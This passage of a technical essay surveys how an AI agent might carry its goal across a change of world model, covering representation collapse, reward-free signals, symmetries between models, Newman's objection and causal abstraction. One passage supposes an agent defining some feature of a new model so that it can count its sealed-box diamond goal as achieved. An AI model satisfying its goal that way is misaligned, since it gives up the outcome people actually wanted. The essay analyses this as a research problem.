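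They made the pole task sparse by shrinking the range of angles that earns a reward to 1% of its usual size, and ran each method with 10 random seeds. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that doesn't use bisimulation, solved the task, but DBC struggled. The failure they recorded was that DBC's codes grew without limit, which is the opposite of collapse, and capping their size was enough to fix the method. In a second task, a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Every method, including Soft Actor-Critic, stayed near zero reward unless the agent also rewarded itself for transitions it had failed to predict, so the cause may have been poor exploration more than merged states. These experiments show that DBC fails under sparse rewards but not that collapse is the reason, so the theoretical support for collapse is stronger than the experimental support. *A Survey of State Representation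 Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists both collapse and runaway codes as weaknesses of DBC.

Experiments on self-prediction show the loss of information more directly. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, analyse encoders that learn to predict their own next code. If φ is the encoder, h the agent's history so far, h′ the history one step later, and g the predictor, training minimises

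‖ g(φ(h), a) − φ(h′) ‖².

An encoder that gives every history the same code makes this zero. It is the empty model again, and Ni and colleagues say that ruling it out requires combining self-prediction with another condition, such as predicting the reward.

In practice, many such encoders don't collapse completely, because of how engineers train them. Training can reduce the error by improving the predictor or by making the target φ(h′) easier to predict, and the second route leads towards collapse. A common remedy, the stop-gradient, treats the target as fixed during each update. Ni and colleagues prove that with a stop-gradient, a linear predictor and idealised training without any reward, a linear encoder that starts with a full set of independent dimensions keeps them all.

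They tested this on simulated robots with codes of 50 dimensions. Without the stop-gradient, the number of independent dimensions fell far below 50 and the agents earned less reward. Adding the stop-gradient reduced the loss of dimensions. On 20 grid-world tasks with sparse rewards, it worked reliably only when the target came from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. These agents were also learning to predict future rewards, but that did not prevent a partial collapse.

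The theorem is about how many dimensions the encoder keeps, and it doesn't guarantee that those dimensions contain what the agent values. In the lamp example, an encoder could avoid the collapse by tracking lamp B, which is no use to an agent whose goal is lamp A.

Newer bisimulation metrics work better, but they still rely on reward to separate states. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, added two existing bisimulation methods to a plain image-based agent, and each made the agent worse on seven of nine control tasks. One fault they identify is that the usual distance compares average rewards, so two states can look identical when their actions earn quite different rewards that happen to have the same average. Comparing rewards action by action improved both methods. One then beat the plain agent on eight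 of the tasks and the other on all nine. But if all rewards are zero, the revised distance between any two states is also zero.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, address the zero-reward case by replacing the true reward in the metric with a noisy prediction of it. They prove that the expected distances then no longer all vanish, because two predictions almost always differ even where both true rewards are zero. On most of the three robot-arm tasks in their comparison, encoders trained this way did better than encoders trained with the true reward. Once the agent finds some rewards, the predictor can carry real information about the task. Until then, the separation comes from the noise. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, it prevents the collapse but adds as much distance between two images that differ only in the background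 as between two that differ in the position of the arm.

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, train an encoder with separate terms for dynamics and reward. The dynamics term is best when the current code and the action predict the next code as well as the agent's whole history would. Both a constant code and a code that records the entire history achieve this. The reward term rules out the constant code whenever rewards differ. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the theory rules out a code that records everything, and they rely on the code's limited capacity, which should push out irrelevant detail.

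On six control tasks with moving video backgrounds, Freed and colleagues' method scored an average of 701, compared with 68 for DBC and 599 for the best earlier method they tested. The largest gain came on a task in which an arm has to reach a target at a random location. They suggest that other methods neglect the target because the agent's actions never move it, even though the reward depends on it. They also note that the encoder discards whatever doesn't affect the one reward it was trained on, so it has to learn its codes again when the reward changes. An agent that doesn't yet know its new reward can't train such an encoder.

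## Which signals can stand in for the reward, and what does each one keep?

The collapse happens because the transition condition alone doesn't require any two states to be kept apart. An agent that doesn't know R1 can replace the reward with another signal that is available in both models. The agent's actions are available in both because they haven't changed, and its sensor readings usually are too. Researchers have proposed several such signals, mostly for robots that learn about their surroundings before anyone gives them a task.

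A small example helps show what each signal keeps. At each step, an agent takes or leaves its umbrella, which determines whether it has the umbrella at the next step. The weather is rainy or dry, and it stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.8, whatever the agent does. There are four states, one for each combination of weather and having or not having the umbrella. The agent earns 1 for each step that begins with the umbrella in the rain or without it in dry weather. If it takes the umbrella whenever it is raining and leaves it otherwise, it earns 0.8 per step on average.

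Suppose a criterion keeps only what the agent controls. It merges rain with dry weather and leaves two states, "has the umbrella" and "doesn't have it". The quotient satisfies the transition condition exactly, because the action alone determines which of the two comes next. But no reward on these two states can express "carry it when it rains". An agent that plans on this model can't take the weather into account. It rains half the time, so the agent earns only 0.5 per step in the long run.

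### A chosen function

The agent could replace the reward with another function p of what it observes. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* analyses this option for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn to predict their own next code instead of the next image. With p as the signal, the network gives two observations different codes if p differs between them, now or after some sequence of actions.

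The paper proves that, if transitions are deterministic, a network that perfectly predicts both p and its own next code never gives the same code to two observations from which the same actions can lead to different values of p. If two observations shared a code, the network would predict the same p for both and the same next code after any action. Their successors would then share a code too, so p would never differ under the same actions.

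In the paper's experiments, the images showed between zero and eight objects, and the two actions added or removed one. Shape and colour stayed fixed within an episode, while positions changed at random at every step. The function p gave a reward of 1 for one particular count and 0 for the others. Although p had only two values, the codes formed nine clusters, one for each count. If the target is four, for example, two and three objects both earn 0, but adding an object reaches the target only from three. Training on p alone roughly separated the counts, and training on the transitions alone collapsed all the codes into one cluster.

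A second network, trained to redraw the images from the codes, couldn't recover the objects' colour, shape or position, so an agent that wanted the objects to be red could not have expressed that goal in terms of the codes. The theorem establishes only which observations must stay apart, so it doesn't require this loss, and the clusters did sometimes spread out during training. When p was a random function of the image, nearly all images stayed apart but the codes no longer grouped by count, which shows that a function can prevent collapse even if it is unrelated to what matters.

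In the umbrella example, if p records whether the agent has the umbrella, the code merges rain and dry weather. If p is the reading of a rain gauge, the code keeps the weather but merges having the umbrella with not having it. To keep all four states apart, p has to involve both, and whoever chooses p has to know this. The paper leaves that choice to the user, who specifies the phenomenon that the code should explain.

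### What the sensors will show

A less selective option is to require the code to predict all future observations. In Ni and colleagues' version, the code must predict the reward and give the right probabilities for the next observation after each action. The agent must also be able to update the code from its previous value, the action and the new observation. They prove that such a code always predicts its own next value as accurately as the full history would, but a code that predicts its own next value may not predict the observations. Even if the reward requirement is dropped, a constant code fails unless the agent's history makes no difference to what it will observe next.

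If the agent can see the weather, a code that must reproduce every image keeps rain and dry weather apart, along with almost everything else. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a code has to keep all the information in the images, whereas the point of abstraction is to discard as much as possible.

Some values are still lost, because two situations merge if they give the same probabilities for all future observations, whatever the agent does. Suppose an agent wants a sealed box to contain a diamond, not a piece of glass, and nothing it can do will ever reveal the contents. The two cases then merge, even though the agent cares about the difference between them.

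Networks trained to compress and redraw images lose more information when their capacity is limited. Efroni and colleagues point out that such a network can reduce its error more by storing a busy, irrelevant background than a small detail that matters for the task. In *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024) found that these networks did badly at navigation. They suggest that the agent was so small in the images that a network could redraw the scene well without recording the agent's position.

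### The action between two states

Inverse dynamics uses the agent's actions as the signal. A network receives the codes of two successive observations and has to infer the action that led from one to the other. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, use this as their only protection against collapse. If φ is the encoder, o and o′ are successive observations and a is the action between them, training minimises the average of

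‖ g(φ(o), a) − φ(o′) ‖² + λ · ‖ h(φ(o), φ(o′)) − a ‖²,

where g predicts the next code, h infers the action, and λ sets the weight of the second term. A constant code makes the first term zero. But h then receives the same input every time and can do no better than guess the average action, so the second term equals the variance of the actions. Any better guess requires a code that varies.

Ivashkov and colleagues tried this on images of coloured dots, using 64-dimensional codes. When the agent controlled a single dot, two dimensions carried nearly all the variation and faithfully mapped the dot's positions. When they added a second dot that moved at random, the codes still used only two dimensions, because the network had dropped the second dot, which is hard to predict and doesn't help to infer the action. In another test, the agent could move a triangle whose orientation changed at random,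 and images redrawn from the codes showed a blur averaged over all orientations. When the agent could also rotate the triangle, the redrawn images were sharp.

Dropping what the agent doesn't control does little harm if the task concerns only what it does control. In a simulated task of moving a cube on a table, planning with these codes succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for a method that prevents collapse by forcing the codes into a bell-shaped distribution. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that the codes may lack information that later tasks need, which they consider "a feature rather than a bug". It is a problem for the agent with the umbrella, whose code can leave out the weather because whether it has the umbrella at the next step already reveals the action.

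One-step inverse dynamics can also merge states that the agent does control. Efroni and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a deterministic example, a kind of combination lock. The agent's first action leads to state a, state b or a dead end. From a, one action leads to a′, and from b, a different action leads to b′. All other actions lead to a dead end. Because no state leads to both a′ and b′, the network can infer the action from the previous state even when a′ and b′ share a code. In their experiments, an encoder trained this way had trouble separating the two. The merger matters because the reward is 1 at the end of one chain and only 0.1 at the end of the other.

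### Action-bisimulation

One-step inverse dynamics also covers only the next move, which a wall next to the agent can affect but a wall five squares away cannot. Rudolph and colleagues address this by using the one-step code as the label in a bisimulation. Let ψ be an encoder such that the last action can be inferred from its codes as accurately as from the full states. An action-bisimulation keeps the usual transition condition and replaces the reward condition with the label condition ψ(s) = ψ(t).

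The transition condition keeps the distant wall in the representation, because the agent could walk up to it and reach a state that ψ does distinguish. Rudolph and colleagues trained encoders on random actions without rewards, then used them to learn navigation tasks. These agents learned faster than agents pretrained with one-step inverse dynamics or several other methods. Replacing a maze's plain background with video clips hardly affected them, while most of the other methods got much worse.

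The method depends on ψ, and its inventors say the main limitation is that a one-step model may capture only some of the features the agent can control. If ψ gives every state the same code, the label condition rules nothing out and all states merge again. To compare an old model with a new one, the agent would also need a single ψ for both, since two separately trained encoders may give the same situation different codes. This method also loses the weather, because ψ can ignore it and the weather doesn't affect where the umbrella will be.

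### What came before

Another criterion groups states by what came just before them. Misra and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for an exploration algorithm called HOMER. Two states are backward kinematically inseparable if any given state and action is equally likely to have come immediately before either one, however the earlier states and actions are sampled. This holds when the chance of reaching one state is the same multiple of the chance of reaching the other for every earlier state and action.

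Efroni and colleagues showed that this criterion keeps noise. Suppose the ducks in their example of a walker in a park never move. Two images with the walker in the same place but the ducks in different places must have different predecessors, because the ducks were in those same places one step earlier. The criterion therefore separates the images, and the number of groups grows with the number of ways to arrange the ducks. In their experiments on the lock, HOMER's encoder identified the states well, but its accuracy fell sharply when they added irrelevant features to the observations.

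Keeping such "noise" helps the agent with the umbrella. Rain tends to last, so a rainy state is evidence that it was raining a moment ago, and the criterion keeps rainy and dry states separate. If a new coin toss decided the weather at each step, rain and dry weather would be equally likely after every state and action, and the criterion would merge them.

Backward inseparability also merges winning a lottery with losing it, because both follow from buying a ticket, always in the same proportion. An agent that wants to win can then no longer represent its goal. The full definition of kinematic inseparability, which Allen and colleagues discuss, adds a forward condition that each action must lead from both states to the same next states with the same probabilities. This separates winning from losing if the prize makes any difference to what happens next. It still merges rain with dry weather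 if the weather is a coin toss, because today's weather has no effect on tomorrow's.

### Whole paths of actions

Efroni and colleagues proposed multi-step inverse dynamics to drop the ducks without confusing the states of the lock. Their algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination, works with paths, which are sequences of actions fixed in advance. At each time step, it extends every path it has kept by every possible action, tries the extended paths at random, and trains a classifier to infer from the final observation which path the agent took. If v is a path, x the observation and s the part of the state that the agent can affect, an ideal classifier gives

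P(v | x) = P(s | v) / Σ P(s | v′),

where the sum runs over all the paths tried. The ducks don't appear in this formula. A path fixed in advance can't react to them, so their probability is the same for every path and cancels. When transitions are deterministic, two paths that end in the same s always receive equal probabilities, and the algorithm drops one of them. If two paths end in different states, any observation of the first state rules out the second path, so the algorithm keeps both. That includes the paths to a′ and b′.

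The algorithm was tested on a 7 × 7 grid world that the agent saw as images, with five coloured ellipses drifting across the picture. It could wrongly merge paths that lead to different states, or fail to merge paths that lead to the same state. The first error is worse because it can hide a state from further exploration. The number of wrong merges fell to zero at 200,000 episodes per time step. At 500,000 episodes, the algorithm compared roughly 200,000 pairs of paths and left 56 separate that should have been merged. This is strong evidence that the method finds what the agent controls, at least when chance plays little part in the effects of the agent's actions, as the theory assumes.

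By design, the resulting model contains no ellipses. If the reward depends on them, Efroni and colleagues use a different planning algorithm, which reuses the list of paths but not the merged model. The agent with the umbrella would have to do the same, because its paths determine whether it has the umbrella but not whether it rains.

*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) introduces a related method, AC-State. It infers the first action on the way to a later state, and it limits the code's capacity so that the code keeps only the information needed for that inference. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) gives a counterexample with ten observations and two actions, in which AC-State merges states that lead to different futures. The paper's method, ACDF, distinguishes them.

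AC-State also requires that the actions in its training data don't depend on the noise. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) tested this in a maze with one irrelevant variable. The variable was largely absent from the codes when it had little influence on the actions, but the codes contained more information about it as its influence grew.

In the umbrella example, this flaw would make the code keep the weather. If the agent already takes its umbrella when it rains, the weather predicts its actions, so the code has to record the weather for an action to be inferred from two states several steps apart. But the signal is then no longer independent of the reward, because the agent's goal has shaped the behaviour the encoder learns from.

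### A code that makes the past redundant

Allen and colleagues start from another failure of one-step inverse dynamics. In a simplified version of their counterexample, an agent starts in one of two rooms, each with its own cupboard, and can't cross between the rooms. One action takes it into the cupboard or keeps it there, and the other takes it out or keeps it out. Every action can still be inferred from a code that merges the two cupboards, but predicting which room the agent will step out into requires remembering which room it came from.

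They therefore require that the past add nothing. An abstraction is Markov, in their definition, if the current code z says as much about the underlying state x as z together with all earlier codes and actions:

P(x | z) = P(x | z, earlier codes and actions).

This normally rules out collapse. A model with one state predicts itself perfectly, but the agent's past actions still carry information about the underlying state. Allen and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough to make an abstraction Markov. One must be able to infer the last action from the codes as well as from the full states, and the codes must satisfy

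P(z′ | z) / P(z′) = P(x′ | z) / P(x′),

where x′ is the next state and z′ its code. Each side measures how much more likely the next step is, given the current code, than it would be otherwise.

In the umbrella example, a code that records only the umbrella meets both conditions. If the agent ignores the weather when it acts, P(x′ | z) is the probability of the umbrella's next position given its current one, multiplied by the probability of the weather. P(x′) contains the same weather factor, so the factor cancels. The definition therefore allows the code to merge rain and dry weather.

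The training method is stricter than the definition. To approximate the second condition, Allen and colleagues train a classifier to tell real pairs of successive states from shuffled pairs. In the umbrella example, the weather matches in 80% of real pairs but only half of shuffled ones, so a code that records the weather helps the classifier. A network trained to the optimum would therefore keep the weather, even though the theory doesn't require it. If a coin toss decided the weather at each step, the weather would match equally often in real and shuffled pairs, and the network could drop the weather.

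Allen and colleagues tested the method on a 6 × 6 grid world that the agent saw as noisy images. They trained the encoder on random moves without reward, then froze it while the agent learned to navigate. The agent learned as well as one given its exact position. Training the encoder with inverse dynamics alone worked about equally well, so this experiment supports using actions as a signal more than it supports the extra condition.

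### Influence over the future

Bastankhah and colleagues derive a criterion from empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent has over its future. For a starting state s,

E(s) = max I(Z; S⁺ | s),

where Z is the policy the agent follows, S⁺ is a later state, and I is the amount of information that S⁺ gives about Z. The maximum is over all ways of choosing policies at random. Empowerment is high if the agent has many policies that an observer could tell apart by their results. To maximise it, the agent trains a network to infer the policy from the starting state and the later state, and this network learns a separate code for each. The code for starting states groups them by what the agent can bring about from them, and the code for later states groups them by how the agent can reach them. A locked door and an open one may therefore share the second code, if chance decides which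 of them the agent finds, but not the first.

The paper divides the features of a state into three kinds: those the agent's actions affect, those it can't affect but that influence the ones it can, and those it can't affect and that don't influence the ones it can. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, both codes leave out the third kind. The weather in the umbrella example is of the third kind. If heavy rain could flood the street and stop the agent from going out, the weather would be of the second kind, and the codes could keep it. Whether they keep the rain therefore depends on whether it affects what the agent can do, which has little to do with whether the agent wants to stay dry.

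In three simulated environments with added noise, the codes responded at least about a thousand times more strongly to the features that mattered for control than to the noise. But they don't always keep everything relevant to control. In one counterexample, two states each offer an action that always leads to J, an action that always leads to L, and a gamble between J and L. The gamble reaches J with probability 0.2 from one state and 0.5 from the other. An agent that maximises its influence never gambles, because the two certain actions have more distinct results, so the codes merge the two states. An agent rewarded only for reaching J by the gamble would value the two states differently.

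A version of the method that looks a fixed number of steps ahead does keep all the features relevant to control, provided those features change deterministically and are sufficiently connected. The codes are then adequate for every reward that depends only on those features. Bastankhah and colleagues present this as an advantage over ordinary bisimulation, which is tied to one reward. But the guarantee covers only rewards of this kind, which do not include the umbrella reward.

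All these signals prevent the collapse by fixing in advance which differences count. An agent in an ontological crisis can test a signal by checking whether R0 is constant within each block of old states that the signal merges. The signals that drop the weather fail this test, because having the umbrella is worth 1 in the rain and 0 in dry weather. A signal that passes may still merge states that differ in ways the old model never represented, and the agent can't use R0 to judge whether those differences matter.

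## Do the dynamics single out one correspondence?

In the heated room, the transition probabilities alone allowed only one map from new states to old ones. The most favourable case for this approach is a pair of isomorphic models, in which some one-to-one map f from the states of M1 onto those of M0 preserves every transition probability. De Blanc concedes that this case may seem irrelevant, since the agent would have no need to change models, but expects few people to object to it for any other reason. If a method can't translate a goal between isomorphic models, we have little reason to trust it with models that differ in structure.

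### Counting the perfect translations

Let σ be an automorphism of M0, which here must preserve the transitions but not necessarily the reward. Then σ∘f is also an isomorphism from M1 to M0. Every isomorphism g from M1 to M0 has this form, because g∘f⁻¹ is an automorphism of M0 and applying it after f gives g. There are therefore exactly as many isomorphisms from M1 to M0 as automorphisms of M0.

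Each isomorphism gives the agent a pullback, R0∘σ∘f, but some of these pullbacks may coincide. Two automorphisms σ and τ give the same reward exactly when σ∘τ⁻¹ leaves R0 unchanged. The automorphisms therefore fall into groups of equal size, one for each translated reward, and

number of translated rewards = (automorphisms of M0) / (automorphisms of M0 that leave R0 unchanged).

Suppose a ring has six states, numbered 0 to 5 clockwise, and the agent can move one state clockwise or anticlockwise. It earns 1 for each step that begins in state 0. An automorphism must preserve clockwise moves, so if it sends state 0 to state k, it must send state 1 to the state after k, and so on around the ring. The automorphisms are therefore the six rotations, including the one that moves nothing. Only that one leaves the reward unchanged, so there are six translated rewards, each for a different state of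 the new ring.

All six translations preserve the transitions exactly, so the error bound for each is zero. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent starts on the state it believes is the goal. Its best plan is to step off and back on forever, which it expects to yield a total discounted reward of about 5.3. If that state is actually opposite the real goal, the agent still expects 5.3 but earns nothing, because it never reaches the real goal.

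The corridor of four squares has no such ambiguity as long as "left" and "right" mean the same in both models. The left end is the only square where moving left has no effect, so an automorphism must keep it in place, and moves to the right then determine where the other squares go. De Blanc assumes that the agent's motor commands stay the same, and leaves open what to do when someone replaces its motors. The agent may then not know which new command corresponds to "left". If the names of the actions may be swapped, exchanging the two ends, the two middle squares and the two moves is also an automorphism, and it turns a goal at the right end into a goal at the left end.

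The formula gives these counts for some of the models discussed so far:

| Old model | Reward for being | Automorphisms | Those that keep the reward | Translated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | In one state | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Ring | In either of two opposite states | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Ring, moves may swap | In one state | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Corridor | At the right end | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corridor, moves may swap | At the right end | 2 | 1 | 2 |
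| Corridor, moves may swap | At either end | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two lamps with toggles | Where both lamps are on | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Two lamps with toggles | Where lamp A is on | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The lamps show that a symmetry need not be geometric. Pressing a toggle switches a lamp from on to off or from off to on, so the transitions don't distinguish the two states. An agent that wants lamp A on can identify lamp A in the new model by its toggle, but it can't tell whether to leave the lamp on or off.

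The problem remains when the new model contains more detail. If f is a transition-preserving map from M1 onto M0, then so is σ∘f for every automorphism σ of M0. For example, if the new model of the ring also includes the weather, which doesn't affect the moves, the agent still has at least six translations.

### What a rule based only on structure can return

The agent might adopt a rule for choosing among the translations. De Blanc requires that the map depend only on the models' structure and that it be an isomorphism whenever the models are isomorphic. When the models have a symmetry, no deterministic rule can meet both requirements.

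To prove this, suppose a deterministic procedure takes M0, R0 and M1 and returns a reward R1 on the new states. If it uses only structure, then renaming the new states must not change its answer except for the names. Let σ be an automorphism of M1, and rename each state t as σ(t). Because σ preserves all the transitions, the renamed model has exactly the same table of transition probabilities as before. The procedure therefore has the same input and must return the same R1. But the state now called σ(t) is the one formerly called t, so it must also have the reward that t had. Hence

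R1(σ(t)) = R1(t) for every new state t and every automorphism σ of M1.

On the ring, any state can be rotated onto any other, so R1 must be constant. In the corridor with swappable moves, the two ends must have equal rewards, and so must the two middle squares. The procedure may still give the ends a higher reward than the middle squares.

The same argument applies to maps. If the procedure returns a map φ, then φ(σ(t)) = φ(t). If σ moves some state t, φ sends the new states t and σ(t) to the same old state, so it isn't an isomorphism.

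De Blanc's maps are less rigid than this, because they can assign each new state a probability distribution over old states. But renaming the states of the old ring must not affect the answer either, so each new state must correspond to each of the six old states with probability 1/6. The expected reward is then 1/6 everywhere, which fairly summarizes what the agent knows but gives it no reason to move.

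A procedure can also choose at random, as de Blanc's program does when it starts its search from random values. It can then return an isomorphism. But if its random choices don't depend on the names of the states, all six isomorphisms of the ring are equally likely, and the agent has one chance in six of pursuing its old goal.

### What breaks the symmetry

To do better, the agent needs something that both models contain and that a rotation or mirror image would change, such as a sensor reading. If a lamp stands at one state of the ring and is visible only from there, a correspondence has to match the lamp's state in one model with its state in the other, which leaves one translation. A less informative label breaks only part of the symmetry. If the floor alternates between black and white, three rotations preserve the colours, so a goal at one state has three translations.

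De Blanc's end sensors distinguish the left end from the right, which rules out the mirror-image correspondence even if a correspondence is allowed to swap the moves. A sensor that detected only "an end" would not rule it out.

The agent's position can also serve as a label. If the agent changes models while standing on the goal, and knows which state it occupies in each model, it can match those two states and so fix the rotation. Action names are labels too, so the ordinary corridor has no symmetry.

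Finally, the dynamics may be irregular. Suppose that in one state of the ring, the clockwise move fails once in a hundred tries. No nontrivial rotation preserves this, so the ring no longer has any symmetry. A model without symmetries has at most one isomorphism to any other model, because two different ones would differ by a nontrivial automorphism. But that one isomorphism may still be wrong. If the agent's new model puts the unreliable move one state too far along, the two models are still isomorphic, but the only isomorphism shifts the goal by one state. The translation then depends entirely on where the new model places a rare failure, which is easy to get wrong.

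The agent's translation is unique even if some symmetries remain, provided that every automorphism that respects the shared labels leaves R0 unchanged, as when the goal is to stand at either end of the corridor. The agent can check this on the old model alone, before it has a new one. A detailed model of a real place rarely has an exact symmetry once it includes actions and sensor readings, so symmetry is probably a smaller obstacle in practice than these examples suggest.

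### When it is open what counts as a state

So far we have assumed that the agent has a list of new states and a table of their transition probabilities, but it may not. Its new model might be a large neural network or a theory of particles, and the agent may first have to decide which patterns in the model to count as states. If it can group and relate these patterns however it likes, structure provides very little information about which correspondence is right.

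The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell had argued that we perceive only the effects of external things and can know only the structure of the things themselves. Two relations have the same structure if a one-to-one matching of their objects carries one relation to the other. In Newman's illustration, a dot stands for each person in a group, and a line joins two dots whenever the two people know each other. "Joined by a line" then has the same structure as "acquainted with". As Demopoulos and Friedman reconstruct the dispute in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, Russell's view lets us say only that some relation gives the external world a certain structure, and Newman replied that this is true of any collection with the right number of things.

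If we number any six objects 0 to 5 and let each "lead to" the object with the next number, with 0 following 5, they form a ring. So saying that six things form a ring under some relation adds nothing to saying that there are six of them. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, gives the general proof, which works the same way. We pair the members of the known structure with members of the new collection, then define a relation to hold among the new members whenever it holds among their partners.

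In the ring example, the dynamics no longer narrow the choice of map if the agent has to supply the transitions among the objects itself. When those transitions are given and form a ring, only six of the 720 one-to-one maps between the six objects and the six old states preserve them. When the agent may define the transitions to suit its map, all 720 maps are valid, and they give 120 different rings of objects. The agent can then choose the order of the objects as well as which one is the goal.

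Newman considered two ways of excluding such artificial relations. One is to admit only "real" relations and not "fictitious" ones, which are defined only by listing their pairs. But such a relation can easily be defined without a list. Suppose the list pairs one object with each of three others and contains no other pairs. If we name the first object with a Latin letter and the other three with Greek letters, the relation holds exactly when two objects have names from different alphabets.

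The other way is to admit only "important" relations. Newman objected that if all we know about several relations is which things they connect, and they connect them in the same pattern, we have no basis for judging their importance. Importance would have to be one of "the prime unanalyzable qualities of the constituents of the world", which he thought absurd. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same difficulty in a 1928 book and took roughly the approach Newman had rejected. He restricted his theory to "founded" relations, meaning natural ones that we can experience, and proposed treating foundedness as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman.

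Russell conceded the point in a letter. He wrote that he had never really meant that we know only structure. He had also taken one relation as given, assuming that coincidence in space and time, which we can perceive, may also connect our perceptions with events we don't perceive.

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the argument. On the first, we know only that some relations with a certain structure exist, which amounts to knowing how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations between things up to isomorphism, but not which things they are. This second kind of knowledge is far from trivial.

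Either reading can apply, depending on what the agent is given. If it has the transition probabilities of M1, the second applies. Newman allowed that a statement about structure can be informative when it concerns a definite, given relation, and the transitions are such a relation. They leave open only the choice among isomorphisms that differ by a symmetry. If the agent may decide what counts as a state and a transition, the first reading applies, and the agent can find its old model in anything large enough.

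Sensor readings limit this freedom only for what the sensors reveal. If the agent that wants a diamond in its sealed box adopts a new model with enough states, some feature of that model will always relate to everything else in the same way that "diamond in the box" did in the old one. The agent could define such a feature and count its goal as achieved.

### Replies to Newman

Votsis denies that knowledge of structure is trivial. We know from arithmetic that 133 and 123 make 256, but if we count two piles of objects and find these numbers, we have learned something about the piles. Likewise, set theory may guarantee that any structure exists, but we learn by observation which one the observable world has. Votsis grants that observation and structure together don't pick out a single set of relations, and argues that we must live with this. A scientist who wants correct predictions perhaps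 can, but the agent is worse off, because two interpretations that predict the same observations may put its goal in different places.

Melia and Saatsi proposed in 2006 that the relations in a theory should be lawful as well as fit a pattern of pairs. The theory would have to include the claim that two properties must go together as a matter of physical necessity. An arbitrary list of pairs would fail this test. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, raises two difficulties. First, knowing which connections are lawful seems to require the theory's account of what its terms refer to, which someone who claims to know only structure has given up. Second, claims about laws change with theories. Physicists once took Newton's law of gravitation to hold for any two massive bodies, but now know that it breaks down for extremely massive ones.

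An agent that changes its model faces both difficulties. Whatever it uses to identify the correspondence must survive the change, and the agent must be able to recognise it in the new model without already knowing the correspondence. Actions and sensor readings usually meet these conditions, but the agent's old beliefs about which connections are lawful may not.

Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that appealing to laws works only if one also restricts which relations count, so the defender of structure may need a notion of natural properties. Such a notion would settle the matter if we had a test for naturalness, but the test would add something to structure, much as Carnap's foundedness did.

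### Any algorithm in any network

A transition probability describes what would happen if the agent took a certain action. So we might hope to exclude artificial groupings by intervening, which means changing one part of a system and checking that the rest responds as the old model predicts. Researchers use a test of this kind, called causal abstraction, to decide whether a neural network carries out a given algorithm.

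Suppose the algorithm has an intermediate variable, such as whether its first two inputs are equal. An alignment map recodes the activity of one layer of the network into new coordinates, without losing information, and reserves some of them for this variable. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the reserved coordinates with their values for another input, converts all the coordinates back into the layer's activity and runs the rest of the network. The network passes if its output always matches what the algorithm would return if the variable's value were replaced in the same way.

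Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map may be any invertible function, every network passes this test for every algorithm that computes the same outputs, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
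- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

The proof builds a lookup table, which doesn't require the network to use the algorithm's variables. Because no layer loses information, each layer's activity determines the input, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm. An intervention creates a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces, and the algorithm specifies an output for it. The map can send that combination to any unused pattern of activity that leads to the same output. There are only countably many combinations, but uncountably many patterns lead to each output, so an unused pattern is always available.

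Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a computer can learn such maps. In one task, a small network received four inputs and had to decide whether the first two were equal, whether the last two were equal, and whether these two answers agreed. They measured how often the network's output matched the algorithm's after an intervention. With linear maps, the match rate fell sharply in the third layer for two of the algorithms, which would suggest that the relevant variables sit in earlier layers. With a flexible nonlinear map, it was nearly perfect in every layer. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80%.

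The other task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's one variable records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. The largest model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start of training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely.

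These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network already solves the task. A network with random weights doesn't solve it, so the map must have supplied the solution. Similarly, an agent whose new model is a neural network could find its old corridor in a network that had learned nothing about corridors.

Learning such a map isn't always possible, though. One algorithm for the equality task copies the first input and computes the answer from it, and every kind of map stayed near 50% on this algorithm. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, since the first input seemed to be present in the network's activity. In the language task, a map trained on one set of names did badly on sentences with other names.

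### Does the map work on new cases?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem's conclusion that, if nothing restricts the map, every sufficiently large network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. They compare this with older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a naive definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They keep the permissive definition because even a contrived map shows how to control the network. But they deny that every such map gives a good explanation, because a good explanation also helps predict what the system will do in unexamined cases.

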